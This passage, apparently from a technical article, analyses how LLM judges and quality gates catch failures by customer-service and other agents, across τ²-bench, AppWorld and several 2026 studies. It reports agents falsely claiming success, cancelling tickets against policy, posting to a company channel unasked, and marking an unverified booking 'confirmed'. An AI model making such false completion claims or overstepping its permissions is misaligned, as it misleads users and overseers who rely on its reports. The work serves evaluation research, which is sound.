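Advani applied this approach to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark publishes graded runs by competing models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The 9,876 usable runs include runs by agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five other models. The benchmark's own check passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

Advani then sorted the failures by their closing messages, using two lists of phrases. The first list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The second contains phrases that admit failure or show that the task is unfinished, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the first list, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

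| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 (36%) | 753 (44%) | 361 (21%) |

Obtaining one false success took 16 runs on average, but 270 in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom can operate the phone and check whether a fix worked, which may discourage agents from falsely claiming success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this and it produced only 15 cases.

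False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it replies. In the runs Advani inspected, the model reasoned that the action must have worked and didn't check. Developers still find the problem in later models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

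Matching phrases is a crude way to label runs, so Advani had people read 100 of the false successes and 100 of the honest failures. They saw the automatic label only after giving their own, and confirmed 92 of the false successes and 91 of the honest failures. Nobody checked the 361 ambiguous runs, which may contain many more false successes, because an agent that apologises for the wait and then falsely confirms a refund matches both lists.

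The false success label also covers some runs in which the agent's claim is true. Suppose an agent cancels a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel, and truthfully tells the customer that the ticket "has been cancelled". The method labels this run a false success because the database is wrong and the message matches the first list. A judge needs the airline's policy to catch such a run. Advani doesn't report how many of the 616 runs are of this kind.

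### Judges close to chance

To test judges, Advani sampled roughly 95 false successes, 105 successful runs and 105 honest failures. Five models judged them with five prompts. Three prompts included the full run. One of these asked for a verdict, one told the judge to go through the run turn by turn, and one added a checklist of things to verify. Of the other two prompts, one left out the agent's closing message and the other left out everything the agent had said, but both kept the tool calls and their results. Three of the models also judged the runs with the benchmark's full task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken.

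These are the AUROC figures for telling false successes from successful runs.

| Judge | Full run | Turn by turn | Checklist | No closing message | Agent's words removed | Full task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
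| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.522 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No figure exceeds 0.65, and most are close to chance. Each figure comes from about 200 runs, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.04, so most of the differences between prompts are too small to mean much.

The first five columns probably understate what these models can do. The prompts, as printed in the appendix, contain the run and the question of whether the agent completed the user's task, but no company policy. For the forbidden cancellation, "yes" is a defensible answer, because the customer did get what they asked for. The judges may also have seen only part of each tool result. Advani shortened tool results to 300 characters when preparing runs for a trained detector, and doesn't specify whether the judges read the same shortened text.

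The low scores in the last column are harder to excuse, because the judge had a list of the expected actions and only had to compare it with the tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached just 0.63. This is good evidence that these three models failed to use the information they had, unless the shortening removed it. All five judges are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

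### Does a confident closing message fool the judge?

Advani's explanation is that judges mistake confident language for evidence of completion. Each of the three judges examined for this gave honest failures a suspicion score 0.27 to 0.36 higher on average than runs that claimed success. The AUROC for separating false successes from honest failures was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every judge and prompt, which means the judges were consistently less suspicious of the false successes, although both groups had failed.

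That pattern doesn't prove the explanation. An agent's statement "I cannot process this refund" is real evidence of failure, and any sensible judge would rate that run as more likely to have failed. The AUROC was just as low with the prompt that removed all of the agent's words, so something else in those runs must have made honest failures look worse, perhaps a call to the tool that transfers customers to a human.

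Removing the closing message is a more direct test. If the message were the main thing misleading the judges, they should do much better without it. Four of the five improved, but by 0.08 at most, and the fifth got slightly worse.

Advani also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote only the closing message of 50 runs where the agent had failed and admitted it. The new messages confidently reported success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of the 45 runs with explicit signs of failure. A confident message can therefore sway a judge, at least when it replaces an honest admission. The experiment had no harmless rewrites for comparison.

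Li ran a larger test with coding agents, choosing at random whether the judge saw the agent's own final message. Seeing the message had no detectable effect on how often any of three judges accepted failed code. The message may matter less to judges of code because they can see the patch. Together, the results suggest that confident language causes some misses but explains only a small part of the judges' poor performance on τ²-bench. Deleting the closing message before judging would probably help little, and it would also hide the false claim the judge is supposed to catch.

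### A word counter against a language model

Advani compared the judges with a much simpler program. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run's closing message, gives less weight to those that appear in most runs, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. "Has been" and "successfully" are among its strongest clues. On tasks that weren't in its training data, its AUROC was 0.83. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

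The paper's most striking claim is that this detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each flags the same share of runs. If both flag their 10% most suspicious runs, the detector's recall is 72% and the judge's is 13%. However, the two figures come from samples with very different prevalence. The flagged faulty runs, as a share of all runs, can be counted in two ways, which must agree:

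recall × prevalence = flag rate × precision

At a flag rate of 10%, the detector's precision is 50%, so prevalence is 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%. The judge's precision is 58%, so prevalence is 0.10 × 0.58 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%. The results are nearly the same at the other flag rates.

| Share flagged | Detector: recall, precision | Implied prevalence | Judge: recall, precision | Implied prevalence | Highest possible recall in the judge's sample |
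|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51%, 72% | 7% | 6%, 56% | 47% | 11% |
| 10% | 72%, 50% | 7% | 13%, 58% | 45% | 22% |
| 20% | 89%, 31% | 7% | 25%, 55% | 44% | 44% |

Advani's counts confirm this. The full set has 616 false successes and 8,146 successful runs, a prevalence of 7%. The judges' sample has about 95 and 105, a prevalence of 47%. When 45 runs in every 100 are faulty, a judge that may flag only ten can catch at most 10 ÷ 45, or 22%, of them. The judge's 13% is poor, since random flagging would catch 10%, but comparing it with 72% makes it look far worse than it is.

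Recall and the false-alarm rate at a given threshold don't depend on how common faults are, so the judge's results can be adjusted to match the share of faulty runs in the detector's sample. If 7% of runs were faulty, the judge would catch about 16% of the faulty runs by flagging a tenth of all runs. This adjustment reduces the detector's advantage from 5.5 times to about 4.6 times.

A more important correction concerns the detector's recall of 72%, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.94 it scored when runs of the same tasks appeared in both training and test data. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.83. If the scores of faulty and correct runs follow normal curves of equal width, its recall on new tasks at the same flag rate would be about 46%, which is still two to three times the judge's.

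AUROC allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on prevalence. The detector clearly outperformed the best judge on this benchmark, scoring 0.834 against 0.640 on the judges' own sample.

But the detector had learned from hundreds of labelled false successes on τ²-bench, while the judges had no training examples. Some of what it learned is of no use elsewhere. Telecom supplies 44% of the successful runs and only 2% of the false successes, so a program that only recognised telecom conversations would score about 0.71 on the full set. The labels also help the detector, because every false success contains a phrase from Advani's list by definition, and successful runs don't have to. Advani hid the 30 strongest clues and found almost no change, but training and test runs could share tasks in that test.

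The detector scored between 0.66 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. This is a fairer comparison with a judge that has never seen the benchmark, and in it the detector was only slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simplest version recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain.

How well such programs work can also depend on who writes the customer's side. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs on the older τ-bench by how far the agent's text differed from that of successful runs. AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did. Real customers differ from both models. A team could use a word counter to choose which runs people read first, but it should train the program on its own traffic and test it again whenever the agent changes.

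### Personal apps and an honest status field

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret a closing message. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which never reported failure. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs with a reported status, 1,425 (76%) claimed success. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, but the result confirms that false success isn't a product of the phrase lists.

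The AppWorld figures for judges are much less informative. The best judge scored an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.95 for a trained detector, but the test set contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge would have been equally suspicious of all 200 runs and scored 0.5. The detector instead separated agents that admitted failure from those that didn't. The judges also saw only the names of the agents' commands, and in one version of the prompt they weren't told the task.

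### Newer judges

*AgentRewardBench* was an early large test of judges on natural agent failures. It compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels for 1,302 runs by agents that operate websites. According to Li's summary, the judges marked too many runs as successful.

Some of the latest models make the opposite mistake and report errors in successful runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges had to find the step where an agent went wrong, or answer that there was no mistake. GPT-6 judges missed only 1 of 47 failed runs, while GPT-5.5 missed 11 and o3 missed 13. But the GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall gives them a score of about 0.18. Two human annotators missed far more failures, 11 and 7 out of 30, but flagged almost none of the successful runs, so they scored 0.63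 and 0.67. Ten successful runs are too few for a precise false-alarm rate, and asking a model to locate a mistake may encourage it to report one. Even so, testing a GPT-6 judge only on failed runs would have made it look nearly perfect.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows that a judge can rank runs well and still give poor verdicts. GPT-5.6 with reasoning and Claude Opus had AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.93 on agent runs, far above anything in Advani's table. Yet the language-model judges in that comparison recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, and between 11% and 23% of the runs they passed had failed. With AUROCs this high, a better threshold could remove many of the false alarms. But the failures in a general collection include many obvious ones, so a high AUROC there doesn't show that these models can detect false successes.

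The same caution applies to Bodhwani and colleagues, who tested newer judges on τ²-bench itself. They ran 25 agent configurations and had each judge rate the conversations in two ways. For the first rating, the judge read the tool calls and the customer's goal, and assessed whether the agent had resolved the task and followed policy. For the second, it saw only the conversation and rated how satisfying it felt. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the first rating had an AUROC of 0.73 and the second 0.49. Of the runs the judge accepted in the first rating, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all runs.

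Bodhwani and colleagues' 0.73 covers every failure, including those where the agent admitted it couldn't help. Those are easy for a judge to catch, so the figure for false successes alone is probably lower, and the 0.73 may not be an improvement on Advani's 0.64.

People did no better when they rated satisfaction. Three raters read 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the 40 they found satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, which is nearly the same as the failure rate of the whole sample. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both agreed closely with these ratings, but that agreement is therefore no evidence that they detect failures.

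Judges still struggle with longer tasks. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on agents that carry out long tasks across several computer programs. GPT-5.5 working inside a coding tool scored highest, with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 81%, compared with 69% when it only received a prompt. In one run, the agent posted to a company-wide channel without being asked. GPT-5.5 rejected the run, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed it.

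A judge can catch false claims of success when the record clearly shows that they are unsupported. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it. The agent then added two events to the user's calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". The run looked like a success, but nobody had verified the booking. The judge in that study could generally spot such claims by comparing them with the tool calls, so Advani's near-chance results shouldn't be generalized to all judges.

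### Keeping the runs that most judging methods get wrong

A tester who wants only the hard cases among natural failures can use the judges' mistakes to find them. Wang, Gu and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) with agents that operate Android phones. They collected 931 runs by four agents across 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each run from a video and screenshots, and settled disagreements by discussion. The labellers judged 439 runs to be failures.

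The team then took five judging methods from earlier benchmarks. Some read the whole sequence of screenshots, while others read only the last one or a text version of the screen. A run counted as a hard case if at least four of the five methods misjudged it when using the same underlying model. The difficulty in these cases probably comes from the model, since a poor prompt or a missing screenshot would usually affect fewer methods.

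There were 48 hard cases with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The researchers read the judges' reasons and grouped the cases under seven causes. A second classification of 30 cases matched the first on 29.

| Cause | Type of mistake | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on the last screenshot and overlooked earlier success | False alarm | 12 (25%) | 1 (1%) |
| Didn't recognise a valid end state | False alarm | 9 (19%) | 4 (5%) |
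| The change left no visible trace | False alarm | 7 (15%) | 1 (1%) |
| No screenshot confirmed an irreversible action | False alarm | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| The screen merely looked like the goal | Miss | 8 (17%) | 17 (22%) |
| The agent did only part of the task | Miss | 5 (10%) | 27 (35%) |
| The agent ignored a condition such as "nearest" | Miss | 5 (10%) | 27 (35%) |

The errors the judges missed resemble those in customer service. In one run, the agent typed a note with the right name and text but never saved it. The judges saw the finished text on screen and passed the run. In another, the user wanted the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London, and the agent reached a page of suitable flights without working out which was cheapest.

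Of GPT-5-mini's 48 hard cases, 30 were false alarms, while 71 of Qwen's 78 were misses. A test set built from one model's mistakes would therefore contain very different runs from a set built from the other's. Like other filtered sets, such a set can't provide an estimate of recall on ordinary runs.

Of the 18 misses that were hard for GPT-5-mini, 17 were also hard for Qwen. A team that used GPT-5-mini and added Qwen as a second judge would have gained very little on these runs, even though the two models otherwise err in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared cases are ambiguous. Some may be, but the misses they describe in detail have clear answers because they concern whether a note was saved.

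## Errors the judge notes but the quality gate lets through

So far, a miss has meant that a judge read a faulty conversation and passed it. In a working product, the judge usually writes comments and fills in scores after reading the conversation. A quality gate, which is an automatic rule, then uses this output to pass or block the conversation. An error can get lost at any of these stages.

On Maya's call, the judge might miss the wrong date (not seeing). It might note that the agent booked the 7th when she had asked for the 6th, but still give full marks because its form covers only tone and helpfulness (not recording). Or it might give a failing score that the gate doesn't use (not acting). The call passes in all three cases, but a stronger model would help only in the first.

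As the refund-desk test showed, a judge can't detect an error if its input lacks the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the same effect on claims that should follow from a source text. Giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%.

### A coffee brand's ordering agent

The judge in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) seems to have had a different problem. They studied an ordering agent from their own company, Lumivate, set up for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu in English or Mandarin, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. A program generated the test conversations from scenarios such as dietary requests, large group orders and cancellations, with five to nine customer messages each.

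The judge gave each conversation a pass or fail in three categories: intent, brand voice and personalization. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. Failing scores went into a file, which the paper calls the ledger, to supply cases for later tests. The gate didn't use the scores or the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

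To create the reference labels, people read the full transcripts and tool calls. They recorded an error pattern only if the behaviour recurred across conversations.

### What the two recall figures measure

In one batch, the reviewers found nine error patterns, and the automated system had captured two of them, a recall of 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, a single analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the gate flagged none of them, a recall of 0% (95% confidence interval 0% to 14%).

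The first batch covers conversations 166 to 196 and the second covers 166 to 265, so the second contains the first. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to the gate, but if the gate flagged nothing in the second batch, it can't have captured two patterns in the first. The two captures probably came from the ledger, in which case the 22% applies to the judge's scores and the 0% to the gate.

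The paper also describes the 23 defects as "in the ledger". If they are there because the judge gave them failing scores, then the judge caught all 23 and the gate let them through anyway.

The gate's code cannot fail a conversation for poor quality unless a hard-coded rule covers the fault, so the interval around the 0% is also misleading, because it suggests that a larger sample might include a few catches. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note.

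### 125 notes and no blocked conversations

The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and checked what happened to each.

| Subject of the note | Notes | Scored under brand voice | Blocked by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and similar safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Cart contents | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
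| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 125 | 121 | 0 |

The judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations or cart contents under brand voice. The rubric had no category for keeping track of the order, respecting safeguards, recovering from a change of plan, or safety. Those four areas account for 15 of the 30 error patterns that reviewers confirmed across three batches.

The missing categories and the disconnected gate cause different problems. A confirmation error filed under brand voice will probably go to whoever edits the agent's tone, who can't fix it. But if the 113 were failing scores, as the paper implies, a gate that blocked on any failing score would have stopped all of them, whatever the label. The disconnected gate is therefore enough to explain why none were blocked.

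Zhang and colleagues say the team needs the new categories before it can pass the judge's notes to the gate. That is true only if the team wants to block some failures and let others through. Most teams would, since few want to stop an order because the agent sounded stiff.

### A dairy allergy

In one of the test conversations, the customer asks what is in the cart, then says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The cart contains dairy. The agent should check the cart against the new allergy before placing the order.

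A reply that cheerfully confirms the order would read well, because the customer has just asked for it. To find the fault, the judge has to connect the allergy with the items from earlier in the conversation and with what the agent does next. The judge also filed this case under brand voice, and the gate let it through. A developer who saw that label would look for a wording problem, although the drink could make the customer ill.

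Zhang and colleagues don't print the judge's note on this conversation, so the note may concern the allergy or only the tone. The case is also arguable because the customer said "anyway". A safety category would help only if a rule specified whether the agent must warn the customer, remove the items or refuse the order.

### Whether the notes were right

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the errors but that the scoring and the gate discarded its observations. The code and logs strongly support the conclusion about the gate. The evidence that the judge detected the errors is weaker, because nobody compared its notes with the reviewers' findings conversation by conversation.

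Two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations from the same generator without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 125 of its 220 conversations (57%). If 20% of the 220 were faulty, at least 81 of those notes would concern conversations in which neither annotator would have found a defect. The comparison is rough because the samples may differ and each annotator missed defects that the other caught. Still, the judge complained about the confirmation in almost half of all conversations, so these complaints don't necessarily identify the faulty ones.

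Sorting by keyword adds to the doubt. A note that the agent sounded pushy when asking the customer to confirm could count as a confirmation error, even though it belongs under brand voice. The judge also put both notes about product knowledge under brand voice, although the intent category partly covers them, so it may have used brand voice as its default.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows how much a judge's catch rate can depend on what counts as a catch. Its judges reviewed answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. Qwen2.5-14B caught 62% and Gemma 76% when any complaint counted, but only 33% and 24% when the complaint also had to give the right reason. Even the stricter figures are uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with the automatic scorer on only 35 of 50 replies.

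### Judges that overrule their own findings

Other experiments give better evidence that a judge can find a problem and still return the wrong verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested fact-checking judges that can rate the evidence on a claim as supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient. Of 150 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose one side for 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 for 45.

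Xu then gave each model the same evidence in a new session and asked only whether it contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of its 44 errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported both sides only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively, so they weren't just answering yes. However, the question directs the model's attention to the conflict, so the judge may find more when asked than it detected while reaching its verdict.

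A second experiment avoids that problem. The judge first listed the evidence on each side, then gave its verdict with the list in its context. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose one side for 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases its list included evidence for the other side.

Xu also tested what happens when a category is missing, which Zhang and colleagues did not. A panel of three judges chose one side for 89% of the conflicting claims without the "conflicting" label, and for 19% with it. Some of that drop was automatic, because judges can't return a label they don't have, but the panel could have answered that the evidence was insufficient instead.

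But a team that adds a category such as "safety" to its rubric should expect to do more than name it. The prompt that produced the 19% figure explained the new label in detail and gave three examples. When Xu gave four newer judges only a short explanation of each label, they chose one side for 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

Combining several judges' verdicts can also discard a correct finding. In 13 of 27 errors by Xu's panel, one judge declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it.

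A judge can also identify an error without lowering its score enough to reflect it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a judge audit 23 packages of research material, each with a planted claim recommending an approach that the package's own log recorded as a dead end. The judge flagged this as a critical error in 22 packages but didn't lower the relevant score as far as the rubric required. In 17 packages, it also rounded its overall score up to the acceptance threshold. In two of the exam answers that Mao and colleagues discuss, a judge identified the student's main mistake but still gave too many marks.

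Liu and colleagues suggest having the judge write only the findings and letting a program compute the verdict. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *CXBench*, which tests customer-service agents in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. If the judge reports any failure, a program fails the conversation, and it logs the change if the judge's overall verdict was a pass. On 120 conversations labelled by an expert, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, caught 83 of the 93 faulty ones and wrongly failed 4 of the 27 correct ones. The team had used these conversations to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

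Blocking every conversation with a bug note is a strict rule, so the judge's findings need to be accurate. Under this rule, Lumivate's gate would have stopped 57% of all conversations.

### Errors in one turn and errors across a session

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the judge catches fewer errors as the evidence spreads over more of the conversation. They rate its performance in words.

| Error | What the judge has to read | How often the judge catches it |
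|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Invented price or total | One turn, plus the cart | Low |
| Item that the agent wrongly says or assumes is in the cart | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent still handing over to a person after the customer says "never mind" | The whole session | Almost none |
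| "Confirm my order" no longer linked to the right proposal | The whole session | Almost none |

In an example of the last error, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks about its caffeine content and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally tells the agent to confirm the order. The agent has to remember a proposal from three turns earlier.

The order of the table is plausible, but the paper gives no counts for the ratings. The ratings also fit poorly with the judge's notes, which discuss confirmations more than anything else, even though the table rates the judge's performance on them as very low. The ratings can't describe the gate's performance either, because the gate caught none of these errors. The paper doesn't make clear whether the judge scores the whole transcript or mainly the last reply. If it mainly scores the last reply, the poor results on longer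 sessions may reflect the judge's instructions more than its ability.

Outside evidence broadly supports this. *Time to REFLECT* found that GPT-5.4 did better on reasoning faults when it scored only the relevant step. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), every judge had difficulty with memory and continuity, where the evidence is scattered over a long history. The human labels may partly explain this difficulty, because people can also reconstruct a long history in different ways.

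A tester can measure the effect by planting the same error at different distances from its evidence. In one version of Maya's call, she corrects the date just before the booking. In another, ten turns about the menu separate the correction from the booking. Any drop in recall then comes from the longer gap or the extra text.

The Singapore set can't show average recall on ordinary traffic because its generator favours scenarios that produce errors spanning several turns. Seven of the eight defects that both annotators found were of that type. Real customers would probably trigger more errors that are visible in a single turn, but the gate would still miss those unless a hard-coded rule covered them. A later statistical correction can't work if the gate flags nothing.

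Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate and giving the judge the state of the cart. They predict that new categories alone would correct the labels but recover few of the errors that span several turns.

### Finding the stage that loses the error

To find where an error gets lost, a tester should save the judge's exact input, its notes, every score and the gate's decision for each test conversation. The last four rows below assume that the judge's input contained the evidence.

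| Judge's notes | Judge's scores | Gate | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the error, and the input lacked the evidence | Pass | Pass | Not seen, for lack of evidence |
| No mention of the error | Pass | Pass | Probably not seen |
| Describe the error | Pass | Pass | Not recorded |
| Describe the error | Fail in an unrelated category | Pass | Recorded in the wrong place and not acted on |
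| Describe the error | Fail in the right category | Pass | Not acted on |

The judge needs a free-text field to record errors that the quality gate lets through. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) holds that an evaluator can't apply a criterion its rubric lacks, but a judge with room for comments can still mention an error the rubric doesn't cover. If the notes don't mention the error, the tester can ask about it directly in a new session, as Xu did, though a correct answer doesn't prove that the judge noticed it the first time.

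With clean controls, the tester can compute paired discrimination separately for the notes, the scores and the gate's decisions, counting a note only if it describes the planted error. If discrimination is 0.8 for the notes but 0.1 for the scores, the rubric or scoring instructions need work. If it is 0.8 for the scores but zero for the decisions, the gate needs fixing.

Before running any model, a team can test the gate on an invented record with a failing score in every category, which is a record Lumivate's gate would have passed.

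## False alarms and wrong reference labels

Before a gate acts on a judge's findings, the team should measure how often the judge reports errors that aren't there. This requires testing the judge on correct conversations, including some that look wrong.

Error-free control conversations seldom resemble real ones, especially if one tidy script produces them all, as in *trajectory-judge*. In real conversations, agents retry failed calls and turn down requests, and customers change their minds more than once.

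### Correct conversations that resemble faulty ones

A judge that flags any booking for a date the caller has taken back would flag Maya's call and pass the clean control, so its paired discrimination on this pair would be a perfect 1. But it would also wrongly flag a call in which Maya switches from the 7th to the 6th, checks her diary, asks for the 7th again, and gets it.

A tester can make this kind of lookalike for most hard negatives by changing the circumstances so that the same action is right. These examples are invented.

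| Faulty conversation | Correct lookalike |
|---|---|
| The agent books a date the caller has taken back | The caller returns to the first date before the agent books it |
| The agent refunds a ticket marked non-refundable | The airline cancelled the flight, and its policy then allows a refund |
| The agent says a gift note is on the order but never called the tool to add one | An earlier lookup showed that the order already had the note |
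| The agent fills in a phone number the customer never gave | The number comes from the customer's profile |
| The agent hands the customer to a person and leaves the task unfinished | The policy requires a person to handle that request |

Correct refusals may cause many false alarms because they read much like the honest failures that Advani's judges found suspect. Correct changes that leave no visible trace, as in the phone tests by Wang and colleagues, may also cause many false alarms.

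A test set usually contains a far higher proportion of lookalikes (correct conversations that resemble flawed ones) than live traffic does, so the tester should report the false-alarm rate on lookalikes separately from the rate on ordinary correct conversations.

### What people made of 1,131 criticisms

*Counsel* instead starts from what judges flagged. Two open models worked as agents on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, and one also worked on 50 data-analysis tasks from the coding benchmark DA-Code. The judges were Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at both high and low reasoning effort. For each step, the judge received the agent's tools, everything that had happened up to then, and the step itself, then wrote a short criticism and a verdict.

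Data scientists with over ten years' experience then read every run in which a judge had flagged something. They marked each criticism as "spot on", as correctly located but poorly reasoned, or as something the judge should not have flagged. Three of them labelled the first 15 runs separately and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.78). They then divided up the rest, spending about 20 minutes on each customer-service run and 30 on each coding run.

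| Setting | Judge | Criticisms | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Coding | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 55 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 28 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
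| | Qwen3-235B | 44 | 43% | 34% | 23% |

In customer service, the same model made far fewer unjustified criticisms with more reasoning effort, and its good criticisms rose from 143 to 217. Qwen3 had the best percentages there, partly because it made fewer criticisms overall, and only 129 of them were good on the same runs. It lost its lead on code, so a team can't assume that a judge will be as precise on one kind of agent as on another.

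About a quarter of the criticisms pointed to a real error but explained it badly. A test that compares only verdicts would count these as caught errors, even though a developer who followed the explanation might fix the wrong thing.

Nobody reviewed the steps that the judges passed, so *Counsel* measures the judges' precision but can't show how many errors they missed. It also can't give a false-alarm rate, which requires the number of correct steps that the judges passed.

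The judge may also not be at fault for some of the unjustified criticisms. The prompt told judges to flag any inefficient or unnecessary step, but a reviewer might consider such a step harmless. The reviewers could also see how the run continued, while the judge saw only what had happened so far. But the reviewers read each criticism before deciding whether it was justified, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge, as happened with the reviewers of video advertisements.

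### A judge that believed the tool

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) reports some judge mistakes in enough detail to trace their causes. In each conversation, an agent answers an opening request and two follow-ups. For each request, a GPT-OSS judge receives only that request's messages and tool results and decides whether the agent fully met the request.

In one conversation, the user chose a meeting slot from 11 a.m. to noon US Central Time on 30 September and asked what time that was on the Pacific coast. The right answer is 9 to 10 a.m. The conversion tool returned 8 a.m. because it applied the winter offset, although clocks are still on summer time in September. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed the error and answered 9 to 10 a.m. The judge failed the agent for contradicting the tool.

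The judge followed the instruction in its prompt to verify facts against the tool record. This instruction helps the judge catch false confirmations but misleads it when the tool is wrong. A team using it should include a few wrong tool results among its correct cases to see how the judge responds.

The second mistake came from missing evidence. A user asked about a cryptocurrency wallet, and the agent correctly reported the two balances that a tool had returned. The user then asked for a breakdown of the assets. A different tool returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier balances. The judge couldn't see the first request and flagged the balances as fabricated.

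The judge's accusation was false, but its failing verdict may still be right, because two tools had contradicted each other and the agent neither told the user nor tried to find out which was correct. A reviewer needs to record the verdict and the reason separately, since correcting the judge's reason wouldn't settle what the label should be.

Cases like this may be fairly common. Gholami and colleagues searched the judge's explanations for words such as "fabricated" and found them in 7.3% of failed opening requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. Agents may invent more as a conversation goes on. The judge may also raise more false alarms on follow-ups, because it doesn't see the evidence from earlier turns. The keyword search can't separate these two explanations. All nine agents scored lower on follow-ups than on opening requests, and nobody knows how much of that drop the judge caused.

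The judge had passed a validation. It agreed substantially with human annotators on whether the agent had met the request, with a kappa of 0.68. On a five-level rating of dialogue quality, agreement was 0.53 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Gholami and colleagues don't report how many conversations the annotators read, and a weakness confined to follow-ups would not be visible in a single figure for all requests.

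### When the answer key is wrong

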